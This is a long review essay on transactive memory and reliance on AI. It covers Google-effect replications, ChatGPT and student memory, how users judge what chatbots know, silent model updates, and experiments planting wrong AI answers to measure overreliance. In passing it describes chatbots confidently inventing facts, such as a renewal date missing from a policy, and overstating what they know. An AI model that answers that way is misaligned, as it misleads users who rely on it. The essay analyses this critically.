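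It is also the only one of the four that a large replication project repeated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reran 21 experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). When an article contained several experiments, they generally chose the first with a significant effect. The original difference between computer words and other words after hard questions had an effect size of 0.368, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). With 234 participants, Camerer and colleagues found an effect of 0.050, which was not statistically significant.

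Wegner had died in 2013, and Sparrow and her other co-author did not answer requests for materials before the replication. After seeing the result, they pointed out some differences in design. Participants in the original experiment memorised a new six-digit number for each word, to keep their minds busy, while those in the replication kept the same number throughout a block of words. The replication also showed people twice as many words and left their mistakes out of the analysis. Camerer and colleagues found no effect when they used only the first half of the words or put the mistakes back in. They couldn't rule out that the change to the numbers mattered, though they thought it implausible.

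Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, then ran a version closer to the original. Participants memorised a new number before each word, and no word appeared twice. Hesselmann also replaced outdated terms such as "Altavista" with words now associated with the internet. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of an internet word and 825 for other words, so the internet words did not slow them down. The data were about five times more likely if the predicted effect did not exist than if it did. Hesselmann tested 117 people but departed from the preregistered plan by leaving out those over 44 to match the original student sample.

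These failures don't bear on the three memory experiments, so they don't refute the whole Google effect. Someone might learn less from a page they have saved even if they don't think of Google whenever they are stuck. The claim that users store less depends on experiments 2 and 3, while experiment 4 comes closest to testing whether people keep a directory.

Schooler and Storm later reproduced the memory effect, but only when participants had already seen that saved information would stay available. This fits the theory, because Ben has little reason to leave the renewal date to Ana until he has found that she can give him the date when he asks. It also means that telling people a computer will save something may not be enough to change what they remember.

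Saving a file can help memory as well as weaken it. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file remembered more of the material they studied next, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first file in mind. Couples who divide up what each of them remembers hope for the same benefit.

Experiment 4 has a more basic weakness, which is that participants had far fewer folder names than statements to learn. Columbia News' *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google* reports that participants believed the computer would put each statement in one of five folders with generic names. They recalled the folder names more often than the statements, and were especially likely to remember the folder when they had forgotten the statement. But each name was repeated across many statements, which may partly explain why participants recalled the names better.

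When these experiments were published, the magazine The Psychologist noted that none of them used the internet, and suggested that people might have remembered just as little if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. If telling a friend has the same effect as telling a computer, people may be treating the computer as a friend. But if writing in a notebook also has that effect, the experiments may show only cognitive offloading, which doesn't require a partner.

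A later meta-analysis, Gong and Yang's *Google effects on memory* (2024), combined 35 studies from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. The effect was stronger among people who browsed on phones than among those who used computers, and weaker among people who already knew more. If this last result holds up, the people who rely most on outside sources also tend to be the least able to check them.

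Individual effects varied widely around the average, from −0.85, in the opposite direction, to 4.38, on a scale where researchers usually regard 0.8 as large. Gong and Yang combined memory tests with brain measurements and ratings of confidence in one's own mind. Some results came from the same or overlapping groups of participants, and the analysis left out unpublished work, in which null results are more common. It also included the 2011 article. The meta-analysis is evidence that heavy internet searching goes along with differences in how people think and remember, but it is not a replication of any particular experiment from 2011.

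### Mistaking the machine's knowledge for one's own

Earlier, Ben felt he knew what Ana knew, so he told a friend that the policy covered rental cars. Searching the internet seems to give people a similar feeling. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments in which looking up explanations online led people to overestimate their own knowledge. People who had searched for how everyday things work, such as a zip, gave higher ratings of their own ability to explain unrelated matters than people who had not searched did. This happened even when their searches had produced no useful answer, so they can't simply have been counting what they had just read as their own knowledge.

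Ward found something similar with general-knowledge questions in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). People who had answered the questions with Google's help became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without it. The effect disappeared when the search results took longer to load. People may mistake an instant answer for something they remembered, unless a delay reminds them that it is coming from somewhere else.

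Access alone can have a different effect. Gong and Yang suggest that people with internet access may be less willing to answer questions themselves and prefer to search. The two findings are compatible, since people may hold back before they search, knowing they can easily find a better answer, and then overrate what they know once they have found it.

These results matter for partnership because a directory entry is useful only if people can tell where their own knowledge ends. If Ben believes he understands the policy, he has no reason to ask anyone. A chatbot could make this boundary harder to see than a search engine does, because it often gives a single fluent answer instead of a page of links with other people's names on them. But Fisher, Ward and their colleagues studied search engines, so their results don't show how large the effect is with chatbots.

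### What students remembered after using ChatGPT

One experiment has tested what people remember weeks after studying with a chatbot. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, published in November 2025, Barcaui studied 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university. All were new to the formal study of AI, although most used ChatGPT or similar tools frequently. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic such as the foundations or ethics of AI. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, course notes, library databases and ordinary search engines, but no chatbots.

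Forty-five days later, 85 of the original 120 students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. They were divided almost equally between the groups. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right on average, compared with 68.5% for the others.

The experiment compared using ChatGPT with using search engines, not with having no outside help. It suggests that students retain less after working with a chatbot than after searching and reading for themselves. One obvious reason is that the ChatGPT group spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, against 5.8 for the comparison group. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap narrowed from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65.

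That adjustment deserves some caution because students reported their own study time and the published figures for it are inconsistent. Barcaui reports a t statistic of 4.92 for the difference in hours, but the averages and spreads he gives should produce one close to 11. If those averages and spreads are right, the two groups' hours also overlapped so little that it is hard to say how the groups would have scored after equal study time. The figures for the main difference in test scores do agree with one another.

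The study's design makes the result harder to interpret. Students were not tested straight after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. Barcaui's graph of forgetting assumes that both groups began at 100%. Each student had one assigned topic, but the test drew evenly on all of them, so many questions may have concerned topics that a student had not researched. Barcaui also did not check whether the comparison group avoided chatbots.

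The students used GPT-4 in late 2024 with ChatGPT's memory feature switched off, so the experiment tested a chatbot that retained nothing between sessions. Newer models can do far more of the preparation for a presentation, which might leave students with even less to remember. They may also be better tutors. Barcaui recommends that students attempt an answer before using AI for feedback, but he did not test this.

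The experiment does not show whether the students remembered less because they treated ChatGPT as a memory partner. Transactive memory theory predicts that people will store less when they expect to be able to ask again, but Barcaui did not ask the students what they expected. His own explanation is that ChatGPT spared them the effort needed to retain knowledge, which could happen whether or not they planned to consult it again.

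Barcaui also did not measure how much participants thought they knew. In an interview for *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), he warned of an "illusion of competence", in which people get results without being able to reproduce the reasoning. In his paper, he presents a similar idea, "borrowed competence", as a hypothesis for others to test.

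### Partner, scaffold or part of the mind

Some researchers have extended the theory to machines. In *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) present a case study of MobileCoach, a platform whose conversational agents work with patients and health professionals. They concluded that people and agents can develop a joint memory, which they call a Transactive Intelligent Memory System. They define an intelligent agent as software that learns from data, acts without step-by-step human direction and fits easily into human settings, for instance by using ordinary language.

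In their account, people treat an agent as part of the team's transactive memory if it is capable enough for the task, and otherwise as an external memory aid. The same assistant might then be a partner when Ben wants to know what a "no-claims bonus" is and an aid when he disputes a claim. This explains why people describe the same software so differently. But the account describes how people treat the agent, and they may overestimate what it can do. A case study of one platform also can't show how common such arrangements are.

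Hopf and colleagues also restrict their theory to teams with at least two people and one agent. They class one person working with a chatbot as an individual using technology. If Ana and Ben both relied on the same assistant, the three might count as a hybrid team, but Ben and the assistant alone would not. The theory therefore supports the idea of a personal memory partner less than its name suggests.

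Several philosophers prefer other terms. Huebner's *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* (2016) questions whether relying on the internet is transactive memory. Critics who share this doubt argue that people merely use a computer as a tool to look things up, so no real transaction takes place. They add that knowledge may be lost for good when a human partner leaves, whereas losing the internet mostly makes information slower to find. This last argument is good for public facts on the web, but weaker for an assistant that holds the only copy of something Ben told it.

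In *Cognition and the Web* (2020), Heersmink and Sutton argued that neither transactive memory nor "extended cognition" quite captured how people use the web. Extended cognition is the view that something outside the head can be literally part of a person's mind. The standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook and trusts it much as other people trust their memories. Heersmink and Sutton thought most web applications were better described as a scaffold, which supports a person's thinking without becoming part of it. They allowed that some highly personalised applications on wearable devices might already be more deeply integrated. An assistant with years of memory about its user seems closer to those applications than to the web pages they mostly had in mind.

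Each term implies a different answer about who should check. If the assistant is a partner, it shares the work, so Ben might reasonably expect it to have checked the renewal date. If it is a scaffold, he remains responsible for what he builds with its help and has a reason to look at the letter himself. If it is part of his extended cognition, he has the least reason to check, since people seldom verify their own memories before acting on them. Not checking would be risky with any record that can change without its owner's knowledge, and experiments have found that people often fail to notice when someone alters a list they have stored externally.

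The choice also affects which research applies. Findings about storing less or feeling overconfident depend only on the user relying on an outside source, so they could hold for a scaffold as well as a partner. Findings about couples who negotiate, or colleagues who know one another's strengths, apply only if the machine keeps a directory too. For most assistants people use, "partner" therefore describes the user's behaviour better than it describes the machine.

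## What users believe an AI knows, and how they come to believe it

Many assistants keep no lasting directory of what their users know, but users keep a directory entry for the assistant. Ben relies on his when he decides what to ask the chatbot and whether to look at the insurer's letter afterwards. His entry for Ana can be as short as "insurance". For an AI, it helps to treat the entry as three beliefs:

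1. The domain, which is what the AI knows about. Ben believes that the chatbot understands car insurance.
2. The expected accuracy. He thinks that about nineteen in twenty of its answers on the subject will be right.
3. The conditions under which the other two beliefs hold. He thinks they hold once he has uploaded his policy.

*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), a paper on students who work with AI, similarly divides transactive memory into people's expectations about where knowledge is, how to get it and how reliable it is.

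Suppose Ben uploads the policy booklet and asks the chatbot when his cover runs out. The booklet doesn't contain the date, which the insurer prints in the yearly letter, but the chatbot gives him one anyway. Ben may have been right that the chatbot understands insurance, and right about its accuracy on questions that the booklet answers, but he was wrong about the conditions. He seldom has to think about conditions with Ana, who is the same person every day, whereas the chatbot may run on a different model from last month's and may or may not have searched the web.

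Users seem to attach conditions to their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people respond to hallucinations (fluent but false answers), only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust. More often, they combined general confidence with some scepticism, and some said their trust depended on the stakes and their own knowledge. After experiencing hallucinations, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said they had lost a little and 31% said they had lost a lot. Unchanged trust is hard to interpret because these participants may have always expected some errors or may have ignored them.

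### How the human sources of entries apply to an AI

People judge what others know from stereotypes, agreements, comparisons with themselves and signs that someone has had access to information. Users can judge what an AI knows in the same four ways, but each works differently with AI.

New users of an AI may base their first expectations of it on human abilities rather than on a stereotype. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that users do this because an AI's performance is hard to predict and companies often design AI to resemble a person. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular school mathematics problems, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder, though the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. Even this weaker expectation was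 mistaken, because the actual success of ChatGPT 3.5, as it stood in August 2023, was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

When people agree on who will do a task, they can learn something about each other's abilities. If Ben asks Ana to take on the insurance, she can reply that she is hopeless with paperwork. A chatbot may accept the job whether or not it can do it. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports interviews with 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI. One complained that the AI acts as if it knows everything even when it doesn't. The participants gave it tasks without negotiating, and compared it to an employee, an assistant or a service provider.

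People can correctly judge that an AI knows more than they do without knowing whether it is reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people AI answers to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that most of them knew little about, then asked for their own answers. Participants agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. They therefore had good reason to think that the AI knew more than they did, but the two models in these experiments were right on only about half the questions.

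Access to information works almost in reverse with an AI. Ben trusts Ana about the insurance because she has read a letter that he hasn't. The workers in the study by Meske and colleagues trusted the AI most when it reworked material they had supplied and already knew, such as by improving the wording of a text, and doubted it most when it supplied facts that were new to them. This is sensible, because they could recognise a mistake in their own material, but it also means they trusted the AI most when they least needed its knowledge.

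### Users who credit the AI with expertise and check it anyway

Eleven of the 14 workers used AI daily or almost daily, and often asked it before asking a colleague. The workers kept consulting the AI and said that they checked its answers, whereas Meske and colleagues had expected from the theory that people would reject a source they found unreliable. The workers felt less need to check what colleagues told them, and one would take a supervisor's word because the supervisor was "much, much smarter".

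To explain this, Meske and colleagues propose that a directory entry for an AI includes a "trust marker", which prompts the user to verify an answer. A marker can be stronger or weaker, so the user can keep using the AI without fully trusting it. Ben's entry might be "insurance terms: ask the chatbot" and "sums of money: ask the chatbot, then look at the letter". Markers are useful only if they are on the right items. If Ben marked every answer as equally doubtful, the markers wouldn't help him decide which ones to check, and he probably wouldn't have time to check them all.

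The evidence for trust markers comes from interviews averaging 29 minutes. The researchers did not watch anyone work, so the study shows that these users regarded checking as their own job, but not how often or how well they did it. One participant with a background in psychology described pasting notes from diagnostic conversations into ChatGPT, copying the results into reports, then going over the sometimes clumsy phrasing and correcting any mistakes. Someone checking mainly for clumsy phrasing could miss a well-written sentence that misreports a patient.

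Participants also said that the AI forgot what it had learned about them as soon as they opened a new chat. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI's memory lasts for only one conversation. Their conclusion does not fit assistants that keep memories between chats, and they do not report which assistants their participants used or whether any memory feature was switched on. A user who has learned that every chat starts afresh may carry this belief over to an assistant that remembers earlier chats.

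### Measuring the partnership with a questionnaire

Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, thought it unclear whether teams of people and AI could develop a transactive memory system. Finding out requires a way to measure one. Akgun and Toker's *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* (2026) introduced a questionnaire for this, TMS-GenAI, and tried it on 437 people in Türkiye and 476 in the United States.

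Three of the questionnaire's six dimensions (specialization, coordination and credibility) come from research on human teams. The other three are people's views of their own ability to think, their views of their own memory, and how much they offload to AI. Akgun and Toker used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The questions about the self and about offloading formed similar groups in both countries, but those about teamwork did not, so a given coordination score may mean different things in the two countries. Akgun and Toker present the questionnaire as a first step towards a validated scale.

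The questionnaire also measures only what users report. Participants rate statements such as "I am smart" and say whether they trust the AI's information. In the statement closest to a directory entry, they rate whether they know which topics or tasks they should rely on the AI for. Like Lewis's scale for human teams, the questionnaire does not test whether such beliefs are correct.

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, then gave a version of the questionnaire to 891 students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, to find out which features of the partnership go with critical thinking. Trust in the AI's knowledge had almost no relationship with critical thinking (a correlation of .027). Specialization and coordination, which formed a single group of questions in this study, had the strongest correlation (.173). Students who reported a clear division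 of work with the AI were slightly more likely to report thinking critically, but the division of work accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers about critical thinking.

Akgun and Toker measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had ever thought reflectively or critically while working with AI on an academic task, for instance by assessing the quality of its output. They asked those who said yes to name the tactics they had used, and excluded 26 respondents who did not give adequate evidence of any. But students would say yes whether they had checked one answer or every answer, so the near-zero result for trust does not show that trusting an AI is harmless. Akgun and Toker also collected all the data at one time, so they can't tell whether dividing up the work encourages critical thinking or careful students do more of both.

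Akgun and Toker asked students how confident they were in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to judge its output. The three answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into one general measure of confidence. This may mean that students don't fully separate the AI's ability from their own, which would fit the finding that people who search online overrate what they know themselves. However, the link between the answers was fairly weak, with a reliability of .615, below the usual minimum of .70.

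### A ventilator that staff knew well

People also hold directory entries for AI other than chatbots. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital, in 45 teams of four, as they treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adapts to the patient's breathing. Every participant had worked with it for at least six months, and for almost three years on average.

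The researchers recorded when staff looked for information on the ventilator's screens, when they asked a colleague, and what happened next. They compared how often one behaviour directly followed another with how often it would do so by chance, and expressed the result as a z-value. A value above 1.96 means the second behaviour followed reliably more often than expected, and a value below −1.96 means it followed reliably less often.

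| First behaviour | Next behaviour | z in higher-performing teams | z in lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | Suggesting a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | Suggesting a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Higher-performing teams consulted the ventilator no more often than the others, but they were more likely to raise a new idea or an objection afterward. They may have better understood what they could learn from its data. More skilled staff may also both treat patients better and voice more ideas. The analysis is correlational, so it can't separate these explanations.

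Bienefeld and colleagues also report a p-value of .012 for a z-value of 1.55, which would be statistically significant. The correct p-value is about .12, so the printed one may be a typo. Their conclusion that only the higher-performing teams showed the pattern depends on the larger p-value. Even then, the difference between the z-values of 3.01 and 1.55 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference in voicing doubts is much clearer.

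The researchers did not make the ventilator give wrong information, so the study does not show whether the staff would have noticed an error. The staff also knew the machine unusually well, because it does one job and they had seen it do that job for years. Someone who uses a chatbot for insurance, recipes and tax has far less experience of it in each subject.

### Reasoning from a hard task to an easy one

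Nobody can test a chatbot on every subject, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these generalisations. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects ranging from law to logic.

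For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimate did change, the change usually made sense by human standards. For example, they would be likely to expect less of a model on metabolism after seeing it fail at chemistry. But a model's abilities may not be related in the way a person's are. Seeing Llama-2, a 2023 model, solve an economics problem about spending and saving made people more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

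Dreyfuss and Raux built an experiment around this kind of mistake. They put together one set of mathematics problems that people find easy and another that people find hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT 3.5 solved 66% of each. With ten problems of each kind, the expected numbers of correct answers are:

| Who solves the problems | Easy | Hard | Total |
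|---|---|---|---|
| People solve all of them | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| ChatGPT solves all of them | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People solve the easy ones and ChatGPT the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Suppose a manager sees ChatGPT beat her staff by 66% to 23% on the hard problems and concludes that it is very good at mathematics. A person who could solve two thirds of those problems could probably solve nearly all the easy ones, so she gives ChatGPT the easy ones too. Her reasoning would be sound for a new employee, but with ChatGPT she loses 1.2 correct answers in every twenty problems.

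Dreyfuss and Raux express the mistake as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

A user with a λ of 0 judges the AI by what is actually difficult for it, while a user with a λ of 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. The manager's λ is close to 1. She reads too much general ability into ChatGPT's success on the hard problems because she doesn't realise that they were no harder for it than the easy ones.

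Experience did not always correct the mistake. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best division of problems between person and AI rose from 55% to 73%. One obstacle was that participants saw results only for their own picks, so someone who gave every easy problem to the AI never saw how well people would have done on them.

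A current model would probably solve almost all of these school problems, and the manager would then be right to give it both sets. But the inference is still risky wherever an AI fails at something people find easy. More recently, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

A more capable model can lead to more mistakes if its users know less about where it will fail. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who asks the first model ten arithmetic questions gets ten right answers. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, a user might ask it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and the ten answers on single-variable calculus would be wrong.

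Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It did worst when mistakes mattered so much that people would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it, but the differences there were tiny, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. The researchers predicted what people would believe using a small language model trained on their survey.

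Judging an AI by human standards can also make people give up on a good source. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might reply with advice on where to install one, or with the best brand of baby food. A person might make the first mistake but is unlikely to make the second. Among parents who saw the more understandable errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger errors. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors were a poor guide to its quality.

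### How an answer's style affects confidence in it

Users also judge an AI's accuracy from the answer it gives. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct from only the question, the answer and the AI's explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns internally to its answer and which users normally don't see.

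They measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers but gets only five right is badly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. It can be measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 59% or 60%, depending on the model, while the models' internal confidence gave scores between 75% and 78%. The models therefore had information about which answers were less reliable, but their explanations did not convey much of it.

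Participants also became more confident when explanations were longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long reply about his policy may therefore make Ben think the chatbot is more accurate without helping him judge whether that reply is correct.

Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were less confident in an AI's answers when the explanations began by expressing uncertainty. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, the calibration and discrimination of participants' judgments about the AI's answers both improved, but participants' own answers to the questions did not.

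The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong more often than they would be on typical questions. This probably exaggerates how much people overestimate AI in everyday use. But the underlying problem remains. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that a mismatch between confidence and reality lies behind many different failures of language models. It emphasizes AI agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, verify a result or ask for help.

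People's trust in an AI answer can change after they use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI answers when they received them and again about 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. Some participants had tried the advice, such as a recipe, and others had compared it with another source. With only eight people, the study gives little idea of how common this is. A researcher also prompted them to reconsider the answers, which doesn't happen to most users.

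### When an update makes a correct entry wrong

A user who has learned exactly where an AI fails can still trust it wrongly after its developer changes it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

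Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She knows this, checks those predictions herself and catches every error. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose predictions she doesn't check. Her decisions become worse even though the AI has improved, because she now accepts 20 wrong predictions instead of none.

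Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of them, so the score is 930/950, or 98%. An update with a high score can still do serious harm if its new errors are in cases the user has stopped checking.

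In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice. They could also work out the answer themselves for no reward. Accepting all the advice would earn nothing on average, so to make money they had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a blue square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received a version that was 85% accurate. Their scores improved if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they scored lower than workers whose AI had not changed.

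Newer evidence shows that language models change in similar ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how older and newer versions of AI models marked essays, and the severity of the marking changed in all five pairs. On a standard measure, agreement between markers improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. A teacher who had learned to add half a mark because the AI was strict would have had to relearn how it marked after each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls cases where a newer version does worse on a specific task "negative flips" and notes that providers rarely disclose them.

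Users may not know that an update has taken place, because a company can change how an assistant behaves by altering the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters without announcing it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine AI model providers in *Silent Updates*. Only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in its safety tests. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of the model, although it publicly recorded at least one of these changes.

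Members of a human group can see when someone is replaced, but an updated AI usually keeps its name and appearance, so users have little reason to reconsider what they believe it knows. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites work by Pareek and colleagues suggesting that telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. But such a notice would not tell a doctor, for example, that the new errors are on her elderly patients.

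## What people do when the AI's answer is wrong

A mistaken belief about what an AI knows does no harm until the AI gives a wrong answer and the user acts on it. Acting on a wrong answer is called overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure this behaviour, pairs it with underreliance, which is rejecting a correct answer.

To measure how much damage an AI's wrong answers do, researchers need a baseline of what the same people would have answered alone. Counting how often people accept wrong answers isn't enough, because some of them may have believed those answers already. Suppose Ben accepts a chatbot's claim that his policy covers rental cars, when it doesn't. If he already believed that it did, the chatbot did no harm, except perhaps by removing a reason to look it up. But if he believed that it didn't, the chatbot replaced his right answer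 with a wrong one.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben alone would be right | Following it changes nothing | Following it loses a right answer |
| Ben alone would be wrong | Following it gains a right answer | Following it leaves him wrong, and perhaps surer |

To find out how people would answer without the AI, some researchers ask them for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Others compare people who have an AI with a separate group who don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court paperwork, took the second approach and counted overreliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. Asking first is more exact, but it may also change behaviour. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), making people decide before they see the AI's advice can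 reduce overreliance.

Overreliance can also result from reasonable trust. Ben, for example, might get 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about insurance right alone, while the chatbot gets 95 right. If he always follows the chatbot, he accepts five wrong answers, three of which he might have got right himself, but he gains about 38 right answers that he would have missed. His trust is sensible, though it would be less so if he had the booklet open and it contradicted the chatbot. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes overreliance as often a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. Interpreting an experiment in which people follow a wrong answer therefore also requires knowing whether they would have done better alone and whether they had any sign that this answer was wrong.

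### Errors planted in reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

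In the first study, held in a university laboratory, 238 of the 359 participants had access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and the other 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation. In the third study, 450 people took part online, and some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right.

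| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants in Study 1 consulted the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because the wrong answer was one that tempts people anyway, and participants working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure. It may understate the effect on people who consulted the chatbot, since it includes puzzles that participants answered without opening the chat.

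Accuracy averages about 51% across the two AI columns in Study 1, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. So people did slightly better overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, probably because they would have made many of the same mistakes themselves. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, more than their accuracy did, and it was not reliably lower among participants who had received more wrong answers.

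Rewards and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20% to 42%. But they also improved people's unaided answers. Compared with unaided answers under the same conditions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without rewards and feedback and about 19 with them. Each person in that study solved only one puzzle without AI, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the loss in accuracy. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so their separate effects are unknown.

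In the second study, a 30-second limit made people less accurate on the puzzles overall. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 32.6% for people with the same limit and no AI.

Across all the experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7.1%. The people who resisted tended to score higher on a two-minute intelligence test and to enjoy effortful thinking more. Those who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers.

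Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answer alone, so someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle and still arrived at 10 cents would count as having surrendered. The puzzles are also an unusual task, and Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". A current model would rarely fail such puzzles without being told to. But because the researchers planted the errors, their finding about how people respond to a wrong answer doesn't depend on how often the model gives one.

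### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

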